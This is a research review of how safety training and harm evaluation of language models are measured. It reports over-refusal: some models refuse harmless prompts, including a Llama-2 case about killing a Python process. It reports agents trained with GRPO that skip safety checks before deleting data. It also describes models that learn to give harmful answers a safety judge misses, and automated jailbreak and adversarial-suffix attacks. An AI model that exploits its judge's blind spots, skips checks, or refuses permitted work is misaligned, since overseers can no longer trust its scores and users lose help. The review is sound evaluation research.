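|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut, disaster | 1 | −10 | −2.64 | −6.87 |
| Shortcut, success | 4 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.98 |
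| Checked first | 3 | 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.98 |

GRPO encourages successful shortcuts more than checking. TAP encourages shortcuts and checking almost equally, and it discourages the disaster far more than GRPO does. Making the penalty eight times as large would hardly change GRPO's signal for the disaster, because the standard deviation would grow too. When Dong and colleagues tried the larger penalty, harm stayed above 94% in the risky situations for all three models.

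When nothing goes wrong in a group, TAP discourages checking even more than GRPO does. If five attempts succeed by taking a shortcut and three check first, the careful attempts have the lowest rewards, and they receive a signal of −1.60 under TAP and −1.29 under GRPO. TAP therefore depends on enough groups containing a disaster. Dong and colleagues made the hazard appear in 40% of training runs and reweighted the results to match its normal frequency.

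They tested TAP on SafeTask, their own set of 1,295 tasks in 64 areas of business. About 12% of runs contain a hidden hazard, and the table shows how often the agents caused harm in those runs. The cautious prompt tells an untrained agent to make sure an action is safe before changing or deleting data.

| Model | Before training | Cautious prompt | GRPO | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 91.6% | 85.5% | 99.7% | 66.5% |
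| OLMo-3-7B | 84.8% | 80.0% | 99.3% | 81.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 78.9% | 70.5% | 99.0% | 56.9% |

Ordinary GRPO taught all three agents to skip nearly every check. TAP made them safer than they had been before training, and they still completed 94% to 99% of tasks when no hazard was present. But the TAP-trained agents caused harm in most of the hazardous runs, and for OLMo-3-7B the cautious prompt worked slightly better than TAP. TAP did much better with Qwen3-8B on CAPE-Bench, where the hidden fact is whether the agent has permission. Harm fell from 31.2% to zero because the agent learned to ask first almost every time.

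Dong and colleagues justify TAP by arguing that users are risk-averse, so the average reward overstates how satisfied they will be. Their argument holds if the reward doesn't already reflect how much users dislike a disaster. If it does, the higher average reward for shortcuts means they are worth the risk. If the penalty is too small, a developer could raise it and stop dividing by the standard deviation so that the larger penalty counts. The main ablation study doesn't include that combination, so it is unclear how much of TAP's benefit requires risk aversion.

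## Which harm categories are hardest to make safe?

### Boxplots by category for risk-aware training

To show that RSA, their risk-aware method, reduces severe answers, Zhang and colleagues drew boxplots of harm by category for four versions of Alpaca-7B:

- the starting model
- the Safe RLHF model from the third training round
- SACPO (P), which averages the parameters of a helpful model and a safer one
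- RSA (P), which does the same with models trained by RSA

The boxplots cover crime, emotional harm, immoral behaviour, insults, physical harm, pornography, privacy and social bias. DeepSeek-R1 rated how harmless the answers were from 0 to 10, where higher is safer, so the harmful tail is at the bottom of each plot. The prompts were the 83 from the Safe RLHF study. The paper doesn't say how they were split among the categories, but an even split would give about ten each. With so few prompts per category, one answer can visibly change the plot.

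Zhang and colleagues describe the plots only in words, without giving medians, quartiles or outlier counts. They call RSA's average scores competitive in every category and say its scores vary less than the other models'. Safe RLHF and SACPO (P) improve moderately on the starting model but do worse than RSA, "particularly in high-risk categories such as physical harm and pornography".

This compares the two methods, so it doesn't show that physical harm and pornography have the highest or most variable harm scores after training. Suppose Safe RLHF leaves an average harm score of 4 for both physical harm and crime, while RSA leaves 2 for physical harm and 3 for crime. Safe RLHF would then trail RSA most on physical harm, even though physical harm is the safer category under RSA. The larger gap could even mean that physical harm and pornography improved the most under RSA.

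How far SACPO (P) trails RSA also depends on the ratio in which its two parent models are mixed. In the group's Elo ratings for harmlessness, which set the starting model at 1000, SACPO (P) ranged from 1059 to 1471 across six ratios. Its best rating was the highest of all 26 versions tested, ahead of 1443 for the best RSA (P). The boxplots don't show which ratio they use, so RSA's advantage in some categories may come from a poor choice of ratio for SACPO (P).

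The paper gives one sample prompt per category, and some are mild. In the physical harm sample, a user wants to punch a sloppy colleague and asks whether to aim for the face or the stomach. The starting model already advised against it, so training had almost nothing to improve. The pornography sample asks for slang terms for adult films. The starting model listed some, and RSA (P) gave a similar list with a warning to keep such material from minors. The Safe RLHF model refused, then repeated the same sentences many times.

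The refusal looks at least as harmless as the lists, but the judge may have rated it less harmless. Zhang and colleagues follow the evaluation protocol of Wachi and colleagues, who adapted the Safe RLHF judging instructions. Safe answers also score higher under those instructions for being useful, so RSA could beat a refusal on "harmlessness" partly by being more useful.

### Three meanings of "hardest"

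A category can be the hardest because its average harm is highest, because its worst answers are the most harmful, or because training improves it least. In this invented example, a judge scores harm from 0 to 10, and each category is the hardest in one sense:

| Category | Mean before training | Mean after training | Worst 5% after training | Hardest in the sense of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 4 | 6 | highest average |
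| B | 5 | 1 | 9 | longest tail |
| C | 3 | 2.5 | 5 | least improvement |

A developer who wants fewer complaints might work on category A first, while one who fears a catastrophe should work on B. Category C might need a different training method, or its prompts might have been too easy to leave much room for improvement.

The size of an improvement also depends on whether it is measured in percentage points or as a fraction of the starting rate. If unsafe answers fall from 50% to 10% in one category and from 10% to 2% in another, the first improved by 40 percentage points and the second by 8, but both rates fell by four-fifths.

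Most tests by category label answers only as safe or unsafe and don't grade severity, so they provide evidence about the first meaning. Tests that compare a model before and after training also provide evidence about the third.

### Privacy and impersonation in commercial models

*Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2025) tested commercial models from ten developers with a tool made by Aymara, the startup where Contreras works. The tool generated 25 prompts for each of ten safety policies, and every model answered each prompt once in May or June 2025. Aymara's AI judge labelled each answer safe or unsafe. Contreras dropped 24 prompts on which the judge applied the policy inconsistently.

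The published results are shares of safe answers. The table reverses them:

| Policy area | Prompts kept | Unsafe answers, average | Safest model | Least safe model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy and impersonation | 22 | 75.7% | 54.5% | 90.9% |
| Unqualified professional advice | 20 | 46.2% | 10.0% | 80.0% |
| Sexually explicit content | 23 | 40.0% | 0% | 91.3% |
| Child and animal abuse | 23 | 25.0% | 4.3% | 56.5% |
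| Copyright | 22 | 23.4% | 0% | 72.7% |
| Self-harm | 22 | 20.5% | 0% | 50.0% |
| Illegal activities | 25 | 15.4% | 0% | 48.0% |
| Hate speech and bias | 22 | 8.9% | 0% | 31.8% |
| Malicious use | 25 | 8.2% | 0% | 32.0% |
| Misinformation | 22 | 4.3% | 0% | 22.7% |

Privacy and impersonation is the worst category, with even the safest model giving unsafe answers to more than half of the prompts. Sexually explicit content ranks third, but the models differ more on it than on any other category. At least one model gave no unsafe answers, while the least safe model gave them to 21 of 23 prompts.

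The test has no separate area for physical harm, which is spread across illegal activities (including making weapons), self-harm, and child and animal abuse. Results were better in all three than for sexually explicit content, so the test gives some support to the idea that pornography is hard to make safe, but little to the idea that physical harm is.

The exact ranking is less certain than you would expect from 4,520 scored answers, because all 20 models answered the same 20 to 25 prompts per area. An unusually hard set of prompts would make every model look worse in that area. Contreras's significance tests compare the models' scores and don't account for this. The models are also well over a year old.

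### Privacy and psychological harm in spoken requests

Han, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, tested assistants that receive spoken requests and video from a camera worn by the user. Their benchmark pairs 2,902 harmful requests with video clips of 3 to 10 seconds and covers physical, psychological, financial, privacy, sexual and societal harm. The share of requests that received unsafe answers ranged from 16% to 87% across ten models. GPT-4.1 judged the answers, and it agreed with human reviewers on 93.8% of a sample.

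Models generally gave more unsafe answers on privacy and psychological harm than on physical and financial harm. The gap was especially large for Gemini 3 Flash, Gemma 4 E4B and Muse Spark 1.2, while VITA-1.5 was more even across harm types. This is fairly direct evidence against physical harm having the highest failure rate. The study did not cover pornography, since its sexual category is about sexual harm and exploitation.

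The comparison between types of harm is cleaner than in the Aymara test because most of the requests were made the same way. A language model wrote these requests from a type of harm, a target and a description of the video, and people then checked them.

The rate of unsafe answers also varied with who would get hurt. Gemma 4 E4B, for example, gave unsafe answers to 62.9% of requests that would harm the user and 50.7% of those that would harm another person visible in the video. The same model could therefore do worse on a physical-harm test made up mostly of dangerous stunts than on one made up mostly of assaults.

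### Category rates for Fable 5 and Opus 4.8

Recent frontier models rarely comply with direct harmful requests, so testers try to jailbreak them. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) ran automated attacks on three Anthropic models (Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and the later Fable 5.1), using 7,826 harmful goals in ten categories. An attack counted as successful if at least four of five judge models, each from a different developer, rated the answer harmful.

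The rates below pool the two kinds of attack that Franco ran in full on all three models.

| Category | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten categories | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Child safety | 10.78% | 5.15% | 5.02% |
| Privacy | below 6% | below 6% | below 6% |
| Intellectual property | below 6% | below 6% | below 6% |

Child safety was Opus 4.8's weakest category, followed by cybersecurity at 9.24%. The child safety rate and the overall rate were both about half as high in Fable 5, so its child safety rate was still nearly twice its average. Fable 5.1 had almost the same child safety rate as Fable 5, but this was well below its average because the model had become easier to break in other categories. Its weakest categories were economic and other crime, social and ethical harms such as hate speech, and bad influence on people's decisions.

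The results differ even more for narrower topics. One kind of attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 on 45.6% of goals involving psychological manipulation. Attacks succeeded more often against Opus 4.8 on exploit development, ransomware and election interference, where the rates for both Fable models were near zero. Fable 5 was the worst of the three on misinformation, which was the safest area in the Aymara test.

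Franco lists neither physical safety nor the category that contains pornography among the weakest categories for Opus 4.8 or Fable 5.1, although violent content was one of Fable 5.1's weaker topics. So which categories are hardest to make safe seems to depend heavily on the model, even within one company.

These percentages come from determined attacks, so they are far higher than the failure rate ordinary users would see. A newer model ran the attacks on Fable 5.1, which may partly explain Fable 5.1's higher overall rate. The change of attacker matters less for comparing categories within the same model, unless the newer attacker was better at some topics than others.

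### Why the studies disagree about privacy

Privacy was the worst area in the Aymara test and above average in the wearable-camera test, but all three of Franco's models resisted more than 94% of privacy attacks. Newer models and a different kind of test probably explain part of the gap. Claude Haiku 3.5 had the best overall score in the Aymara test, but it gave unsafe answers to 54.5% of the privacy and impersonation prompts, even without an elaborate attack.

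The labels also cover different things. Aymara's policy forbids invented personal details and any content falsely attributed to a real person, so a made-up celebrity confession could break it. Franco's privacy category covers leaked personal data, tracking and surveillance, while imitating someone's persona comes under intellectual property and deepfakes come under information and politics. A model that protects home addresses but writes fake speeches attributed to politicians would therefore look unsafe in Aymara's study and safe in Franco's privacy category.

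Physical harm has the same problem. *SalamahBench* (2026), an Arabic safety benchmark, combines several datasets by mapping their labels to a common list from MLCommons, an industry consortium. The list has no exact match for one dataset's "physical harm" category, so those prompts go into "Others". Violence from another dataset goes into "Violent Crimes". Someone reading only the combined results couldn't tell how a model did on the original physical harm prompts.

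### Which meaning each study supports

Two studies described earlier also give some evidence about the tail. Abhishek and colleagues ranked kinds of harm by both mean and CVaR. Wang and colleagues measured the rate of catastrophic answers, a kind of exceedance rate, and found that it was higher for cybercrime than for chemical and biological harm in five of six models in the conversations they tested.

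| Study | Hardest categories | Meaning it supports | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Physical harm and pornography, for Safe RLHF and SACPO compared with RSA | Least improvement, weakly | About ten prompts per category and no published medians |
| Contreras | Privacy and impersonation, then professional advice and sexual content | Highest average | One strict policy per area, 20 to 25 prompts |
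| Han and colleagues | Privacy and psychological harm | Highest average | Only assistants that use video and sound |
| Franco | Child safety for Opus 4.8; crime, social harms and bad influence on decisions for Fable 5.1 | Highest average under attack | Doesn't grade how severe the answers are |
| Abhishek and colleagues | Unreliable claims by mean, bias by CVaR | Highest average and longest tail | Different scoring formulas for each kind of harm |
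| Wang and colleagues | Cybercrime | Longest tail, measured by exceedance rate | Compares only two categories |

Physical harm doesn't have the highest average in any of these studies, and sexual content comes close to the highest only in the Aymara test. In the table, only the comparison by Zhang and colleagues supports singling out "physical harm and pornography", and it measures how far two training methods lag behind a third.

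Evidence on improvement is the most limited, because measuring improvement requires testing the same prompts before and after the same training. Child safety doesn't look especially resistant to improvement in Franco's results, since Fable 5's rate was about half of Opus 4.8's both in that category and overall. But Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 are different models, so the difference can't be attributed to any one training method.

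Researchers could measure the tail in each harm category by labelling a new model's answers with the categories and severity levels that Ji and colleagues used in PKU-SafeRLHF. This would show whether the model fails often but mildly in one category and rarely but severely in another.

### Requests with legitimate uses

Some categories may be harder to make safe because more of the requests in them could come from honest users. A satirist may want a fake speech by a politician, and a teacher may want a frank explanation of sex. Helping everyone who makes such requests would sometimes break the policy, but refusing them all would make the model less useful.

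The Aymara ranking fits this fairly well. The three worst areas all include ordinary requests, while few people have a good reason to ask for a phishing message. Misinformation may be the easiest because the best answer is usually also the safest. If a user asks whether vaccines cause autism, saying that they don't both helps the user and follows the policy. A category may therefore be easier to make safe when an answer exists that satisfies the honest user without helping anyone do harm. Safe-completion training rewards such answers directly.

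Cybersecurity in Opus 4.8 also fits, because defenders and attackers need similar knowledge. Child safety fits less well. Parents and teachers have reasons to ask about grooming, but many child safety requests have no acceptable purpose, and this was still Opus 4.8's weakest category.

### Policies that disagree on adult content

A model can follow its developer's rules and still fail a stricter test. For example, Aymara's policy forbids all erotic content, even about fictional adults, and one of the example requests used to guide the tool was for a love scene in fan fiction. A model that writes such a scene fails the test even if its developer allows it.

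Failure rates for sexual content ranged from 0% to 91.3%, as we'd expect if policies differed between models. The low end shows that models can clearly avoid these failures when trained to do so. But some of the least safe models also did poorly in other categories, so poor safety training probably explains part of the range.

All 20 models did badly on privacy and impersonation. Contreras suggests that developers may regard imitations of public figures as creative or satirical. The poor results could reflect either a shared, looser policy among developers or a shared failure. Scoring the same answers under both a strict and a permissive policy would help show which.

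### Harm from the text and harm from later action

An insult or threat can do harm as soon as someone reads it, while instructions for a weapon do physical harm only if someone follows them. Models might be worse at avoiding physical harm because they have to predict what the user will do next, or better at it because the possible injury is so obvious.

The evidence doesn't show that harms caused by words alone are consistently harder or easier to prevent than harms that require later action. In the wearable-camera test, psychological harm, which often came from words alone, had a high failure rate, while physical harm, which requires later action, had a low one. But privacy violations such as secretly filming someone also require later action, and their failure rate was high. In the Aymara test, hate speech, which is harmful as text, was one of the safest areas.

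Han and colleagues also checked whether models understood the requests. They asked each model what the user intended and who could get hurt, then compared this with what the model did:

| Model | Unsafe answers | Unsafe despite understanding the harm | Unsafe without understanding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 86.6% | 24.0% | 62.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.7% | 35.6% | 22.1% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 54.3% | 17.7% | 36.7% |
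| Muse Spark 1.2 | 15.9% | 9.9% | 6.0% |

For Gemini 3 Flash and Muse Spark 1.2, most unsafe answers came after the model had recognised the harm. Gemini once correctly described the privacy harm of a hidden camera and still suggested places to hide it. Better prediction of consequences wouldn't fix that, but it might help more with harm to the user. Models understood harm to the user least in five of the six types of harm, and often judged such requests entirely harmless.

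### Thin training data

Models may fail more often in some categories simply because developers trained them on fewer examples from those categories. Contreras notes that the safest areas in the Aymara test match long-standing rules for moderating online content. The 14-category list used for Safe RLHF has no separate category for impersonation, professional advice or copyright. The Aymara areas that cover these had average failure rates of 75.7%, 46.2% and 23.4%.

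This evidence is suggestive at best, because commercial developers use their own data and don't have to follow a public list. Sexual content has its own category on that list but was still the third-worst area. A proper test would train copies of the same model on different numbers of examples from one category, which none of these studies did.

### Prompts of unequal difficulty

A category looks harder to make safe if testers write harder prompts for it, as they did for sexual content in the Aymara test. Contreras gave the tool that wrote the prompts hand-written examples for sexual content, hate speech and copyright. Only sexual content also got extra instructions, which told the tool to make the prompts more explicit and challenging. Hate speech still had only 8.9% unsafe answers, so examples alone don't make a category look unsafe, but the extra instructions may have made sexual content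 look less safe.

Easy prompts distort measures of improvement. Suppose the starting model already answers eight of ten physical harm prompts safely. Perfect training can then lower the unsafe share by only 20 percentage points, while a category in which the model first answered all ten prompts unsafely could improve by 100. Physical harm would seem harder to make safe only because the model handled it better at the start. The question about punching a colleague suggests that this could happen in the Safe RLHF prompts.

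### Judges that treat categories differently

Scorers can also be stricter or less consistent in some categories. Of the 24 prompts that Contreras dropped for inconsistent scoring, five were about professional advice, a fifth of the prompts in that area, and none were about illegal activities or malicious use. Some policies were evidently harder for the judge to apply than others, and this may also affect the remaining prompts to a lesser extent.

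A human rater checked 226 answers and agreed with the judge on 93% of them, but the sample included only about 22 answers per area. If the judge were wrong 20% of the time in one area, the rater would still have about a 15% chance of finding two errors or fewer there. The check therefore supports the overall average better than the ranking of areas.

Franco had five judges rate the same 6,840 answers. The strictest called 66.5% of them harmful and the most lenient 20.0%. Franco argues that this disagreement doesn't change the gaps between the three target models because it affects them all alike, but it may not affect all harm categories alike. If the most lenient judge were especially reluctant to call financial advice harmful, for example, a successful attack there would need the votes of all four other judges, and the category would look safer than it is.

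## Could a shorter tail come from the scoring or from refusals?

A trained model can show a shorter tail than its reference model without becoming safer. The scorer may miss the harm, especially if training optimized the model for that same scorer's ratings. The model may refuse so often that it rarely helps anyone, or the difference may be noise.

### The same answers under different scorers

*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) used the scorer from each of five harm benchmarks to rate answers to the prompts from all five. Thirteen open models answered each prompt once, and every scorer rated the same answers, so differences between scorers can't come from random sampling. The last column shows how each scorer rated the answers to the ForbiddenQuestions prompts.

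| Scorer | What counts as unsafe | Unsafe, own prompts | Unsafe, ForbiddenQuestions prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | Specific harmful details | 0.201 | 0.12 |
| StrongREJECT | A specific, convincing answer | 0.211 | 0.45 |
| HEx-PHI | Compliance that breaks policy | 2.508 on a scale of 1 to 5 | 0.29 |
| HarmEval | Any ethical concern | 0.568 | 0.35 |
| ForbiddenQuestions | Some level of answer | 0.974 | 0.974 |

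The ForbiddenQuestions scorer also gave nearly the highest possible score on the other benchmarks' prompts, so the 0.974 is due to the scorer rather than the prompts. The scorer counts almost everything as unsafe, so it could hardly detect a shorter tail if training produced one.

Changing the scorer moved a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did, with median standard deviations of 0.155 and 0.099. The evidence is only suggestive. The scorer had the larger effect for eight of the 13 models, and the gap was widest for specialised models and models edited to stop refusing.

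Large differences between models mostly held when the benchmark changed. Gemma-2 always ranked among the three safest models, but the rank of a model fine-tuned for finance varied across nine positions. A modest improvement from training could therefore disappear with a different scorer.

The benchmarks ranked models similarly on adult content (average correlation 0.85) and physical harm (0.80), but not on privacy (0.29). However, within a single benchmark, rankings for physical harm correlated about as strongly with rankings for the other categories (also 0.80). The similar rankings on physical harm may therefore reflect how safe each model is in general rather than how it handles physical harm in particular.

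### Different definitions of a successful attack

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Many of the others left the definition to whichever classifier or judge they used.

The group then applied eight common evaluators to 1,040 answers from two Llama models. The prompts came from GCG, an attack that adds an automatically optimised string of characters to a harmful request. One author labelled every answer and found 48 harmful ones, or 4.6%. These are the results for four of the evaluators:

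| Evaluator | Harmful answers caught, of 48 | Harmless answers flagged, of 992 | Measured harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 41 | 27 | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 45 | 20 | 6.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | 27 | 6 | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 13 | 45 | 5.6% |

OpenAI Moderation's rate is only one percentage point above the human one because its misses and false alarms nearly cancelled out. More than three-quarters of the answers it flagged were harmless. Cohen's kappa is a better check because it measures agreement on individual answers, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa with the human labels ranged from 0.81 for a GPT-4o judge with written criteria to 0.21 for OpenAI Moderation.

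OpenAI Moderation scores the answer without the question. Of the 34 harmless Llama-3 answers it flagged, 32 were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. Training a model to refuse without repeating the word "bomb" could therefore lower its harm score without making it safer.

Which model appears safer can also depend on the evaluator. The HarmBench classifier flagged 4.4% of Llama-2's answers and 1.9% of Llama-3's as harmful, while OpenAI Moderation flagged 3.5% and 7.7%. By human labels, the rates were similar, at 4.2% and 5.0%.

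The measured rate also depends on the cutoff. With one judge that rated answers from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6% when ratings of 3 or more counted as harmful and 1.3% when only a 5 did. All these comparisons depend on one person's labels, which could be wrong.

### Why false alarms matter most when harm is rare

Suppose one answer in 1,000 is harmful, and a judge flags every harmful answer but also 1% of harmless ones. Among 100,000 answers, it correctly flags 100 and wrongly flags 999. About ten in eleven flagged answers are therefore harmless, and the measured rate is about 11 times the true rate.

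In general, if *p* is the true harm rate, *t* is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches and *f* is the share of harmless answers that it flags, then

$$\text{measured rate} = t\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

When *p* is small, the second term can be much larger than the first. A change in false alarms can then look like a change in safety:

| Model | True harm rate | False-alarm rate | Measured rate |
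|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.10% | 1.0% | 1.10% |
| Half as much harm | 0.05% | 1.0% | 1.05% |
| Same harm, half as many false alarms | 0.10% | 0.5% | 0.60% |

Halving the false alarms lowers the measured rate by nearly half, whereas halving the harm barely changes it. Training could easily halve the false alarms because it changes how a model writes. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) found in *Safer or Luckier?* that apologetic wording alone could skew judges' preferences by up to 98%.

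A false-alarm rate of 1% is optimistic for difficult material. The evaluator in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) flagged 37.9% of safe answers and missed 16.4% of hazardous ones. In *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a test of judges on Chinese safety questions, false-alarm rates ranged from 3.13% for WildGuard to 68.88% for PolyGuard. These tests used disguised or reworded requests, so the rates would probably be lower for plain refusals, which are easier to judge.

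Judges disagree strongly about rare harm. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) used two language models to judge the same answers from Llama-3.1-8B to prompts about demographic groups. One judge found harm in 0.11% of the answers and the other in 1.12%. Switching judges can therefore change the measured rate about as much as a tenfold improvement from training would.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

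The formula can be rearranged to recover the true rate, a correction known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

$$p = \frac{\text{measured rate} - f}{t - f}$$

*Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the same relation to set a pass mark. If the highest acceptable harm rate is α, the judge's measured rate should stay below *f* + (*t* − *f*)α. Both versions use a sample of human labels to estimate *t* and *f*.

This correction works well for common failures but poorly for rare ones. In the example, the measured rate is 1.10% and *f* is 1%, which gives the correct answer of 0.1%. If the tester had estimated *f* as 0.9%, the corrected harm rate would double, and at 1.1% it would be about zero. To get a standard error of a tenth of the true harm rate, the tester would have to estimate *f* from about a million harmless answers labeled by humans.

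It is much cheaper to have people check only the flagged answers, about 1,100 out of 100,000 in the example. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) did this for 6,642 answers to attacks on four open models, all of which one automatic judge had flagged. By the paper's counts, people considered only 1,437 of them harmful, or 22%. (The text prints the percentages for harmful and harmless answers the wrong way round.)

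Four other judges did only slightly better than chance on a balanced subset of these answers. The sample contained only answers that had already triggered one judge, which left out most of the easy cases, so the result doesn't show that safety judges perform this poorly in general.

False alarms also accumulate when a tester samples repeatedly and keeps the worst score. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an attack that tries many variations of a prompt appeared to be the most successful but was the least successful after correction for false alarms. Expected maximum toxicity has the same weakness, because one false alarm among 25 answers can determine a prompt's score.

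Checking flagged answers can't reveal the harm that a judge misses. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge that evaluated transaction agents and caught only about a fifth of the defects. With such a judge, a measured rate of 10% could mean a true rate of 29% to 56%. We can learn almost nothing from a measured rate of zero until people have checked how much the judge misses.

### Training and testing with the same cost model

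Missed harm is a bigger problem when the same scorer guides training, because the model gets rewarded for harmful answers that the scorer considers safe. In this invented example, the scorer catches 90 of 100 harmful answers before training:

| Model, 1,000 answers | Harmful answers | Caught by the scorer | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Training removes only what the scorer catches | 10 | 0 | 10 |
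| Training also moves harm into the blind spot | 40 | 0 | 40 |

Both trained models are safer than before and get a perfect result from the scorer, but one gives four times as many harmful answers as the other.

Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, looked for this effect while training Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Their main judge, Jev, is a commercial model that returns the probability that an answer is harmful. In a test before training, Jev confidently rated 30 of 267 harmful answers as harmless and never confidently rated a harmless answer as harmful. The reward for answers to harmful prompts was one minus Jev's probability of harm. They used a separate judge, Qwen3Guard, to measure what Jev missed.

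In the main Llama run, harmful answers that Jev confidently passed fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of all answers to harmful prompts. Their number fell in all 11 runs that used Jev's probability as the reward, though the drop was statistically significant in only seven. But in most runs they made up a growing share of the remaining harmful answers. Training therefore made the models safer, but by less than one would conclude from Jev's scores.

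The result was worse when the group rounded the reward to 1 if Jev's probability was below 0.5 and to 0 otherwise. The rate of confident misses rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in the two runs. Yet HarmBench attacks succeeded about 16% of the time, down from 28.7% before training, so someone who looked only at that benchmark would have seen a clear improvement.

The same problem may partly explain why the cost model that Peng and colleagues used in training rated far fewer answers unsafe than GPT-4 did, although the two mostly scored answers to different prompts.

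### What an independent judge and new prompts can rule out

Testing on new prompts can show that a model hasn't just learned good answers to the training prompts, but it can't rule out that the model is exploiting the scorer, because a style that fools the scorer may work on any prompt. The new prompts also need to be of a different kind from the training prompts. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, warn that a model trained against attacks from one dataset will look more robust on that dataset and on similar ones.

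A separate judge can reveal errors that are specific to the training scorer, but not errors that both share, so judges can agree and still be wrong. Llama Guard 3 confidently missed 15 of the 30 harmful answers that Jev had confidently passed. If their errors were independent, it would have missed about three. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, one judge assessed 54% of answers correctly overall, but only 17% of those that the other three judges all got wrong.

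The HarmBench test of RAD in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* used new prompts and a new judge, so it is better evidence than the training cost model's scores. It can't rule out errors that the judge and the cost model share.

Human checks can find errors that scorers share, though people also disagree. Lee and colleagues had two people label 200 answers from late in training. Among the answers that Jev confidently passed but Qwen3Guard flagged, only 13.3% were harmful according to the final human label, so relying on Qwen3Guard's flags would greatly overestimate how many harmful answers Jev missed.

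The human labels also include ten harmful answers that Jev had confidently passed. GPT-4o-mini flagged none of these, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 flagged only one. But the two people did not initially agree that any of the ten was harmful, and their overall agreement was low (kappa = 0.21). The harmful answers missed in this sample seem to be mostly borderline rather than obviously severe.

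### A model that refuses everything has no tail

*Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) points out that a model can meet any limit on risk by never answering. Refusing harmful requests is a real improvement, but evaluators also need to check that the model still helps with harmless ones. They can measure how useful it is on ordinary requests and how often it refuses harmless prompts that look harmful. For example, Al Hasan and Biswas report that Llama-2 refused to answer "How do I kill a Python process?" because it wouldn't help to harm a living being.

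Two defences can allow similar rates of successful attacks but differ widely in how often they refuse harmless prompts, so it matters to check both. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) compared two defences with about the same attack success rate on HarmBench. On 1,000 harmless prompts from OR-Bench-Hard, the original model refused 53%, one defended model refused 66% and the other refused 99%.

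Some of those refusals may be reasonable. Beyer and colleagues object that OR-Bench includes ambiguous prompts, such as a request for an email that resembles a phishing attempt. The increase in the refusal rate over the original model is therefore more informative than the rate itself.

The experiments with Jev show that a test needs both checks. The first two result columns give attack success on HarmBench and refusals on OR-Bench-Hard. The last column gives the share of helpfulness comparisons that the trained model won against the original. Each cell for a trained model gives results from two runs.

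| Model and training | Successful attacks | Harmless prompts refused | Helpfulness wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 28.7% | 28.7% | – |
| Llama, Jev's probability | 4.0%, 15.3% | 25.6%, 15.7% | 22.7%, 34.1% |
| Llama, with a helpfulness reward | 1.7%, 3.3% | 42.8%, 22.9% | 59.4%, 53.2% |
| Qwen, original | 24.0% | 17.9% | – |
| Qwen, Jev's probability | 5.3%, 4.7% | 47.8%, 76.9% | 16.8%, 19.7% |
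| Qwen, with a helpfulness reward | 2.7%, 11.7% | 70.2%, 26.6% | 44.1%, 46.5% |

Training with Jev's probability alone made Llama refuse fewer harmless prompts, but its answers became much less helpful, which a refusal test would not have detected. Adding a helpfulness reward fixed this problem for Llama, although one of the two runs then refused far more harmless prompts than the original model.

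High refusal rates don't guarantee safety. Across 21 open models, Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation (−0.03) between refusing harmless prompts and complying with harmful ones. Airavata-7B refused 40.7% of the harmless prompts on OR-Bench and still gave harmful answers to 11.7% of the toxic ones. Qwen-2.5-7B refused only 0.8% of the harmless prompts and gave harmful answers to 0.16% of the toxic ones.

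This correlation compares models from different developers. It doesn't rule out that training a model to refuse more would reduce harm, so researchers still have to test refusals before and after training. Refusals are easy to measure. The two judges' refusal rates had a correlation of 0.99 across models and benchmarks, compared with 0.36 for their harm rates.

### Small datasets, few seeds and decoding choices

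According to Beyer and colleagues, common harm datasets contain only 100 to 500 prompts, and some studies use as few as 40. If a model fails on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% interval for its true failure rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%, and tail measures are even noisier.

Small samples and judge errors can combine. Beyer and colleagues reanalysed a comparison of OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the 313 StrongREJECT prompts. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two models were equally safe.

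| Who judged the answers | o1, safe | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, safe | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic judge | 87.5% | 78.9% | 0.004 |
| People | 92% | 90% | 0.38 |

The automatic judge scored both models too harshly, and Claude much more so, which made a small and uncertain difference look highly significant. Using more prompts wouldn't have removed this bias. OpenAI's original paper also used larger internal datasets, and Beyer and colleagues consider its overall findings sound.

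Results also vary between training runs. With Jev's probability as the reward, attacks on Llama succeeded 4.0% of the time with one random seed and 15.3% with another. In a variant that sent uncertain cases to a second judge, the rates for Qwen were 6.0% and 23.7% with different seeds, compared with 24.0% for the untrained model, so a single run could have shown either a large reduction or almost no effect.

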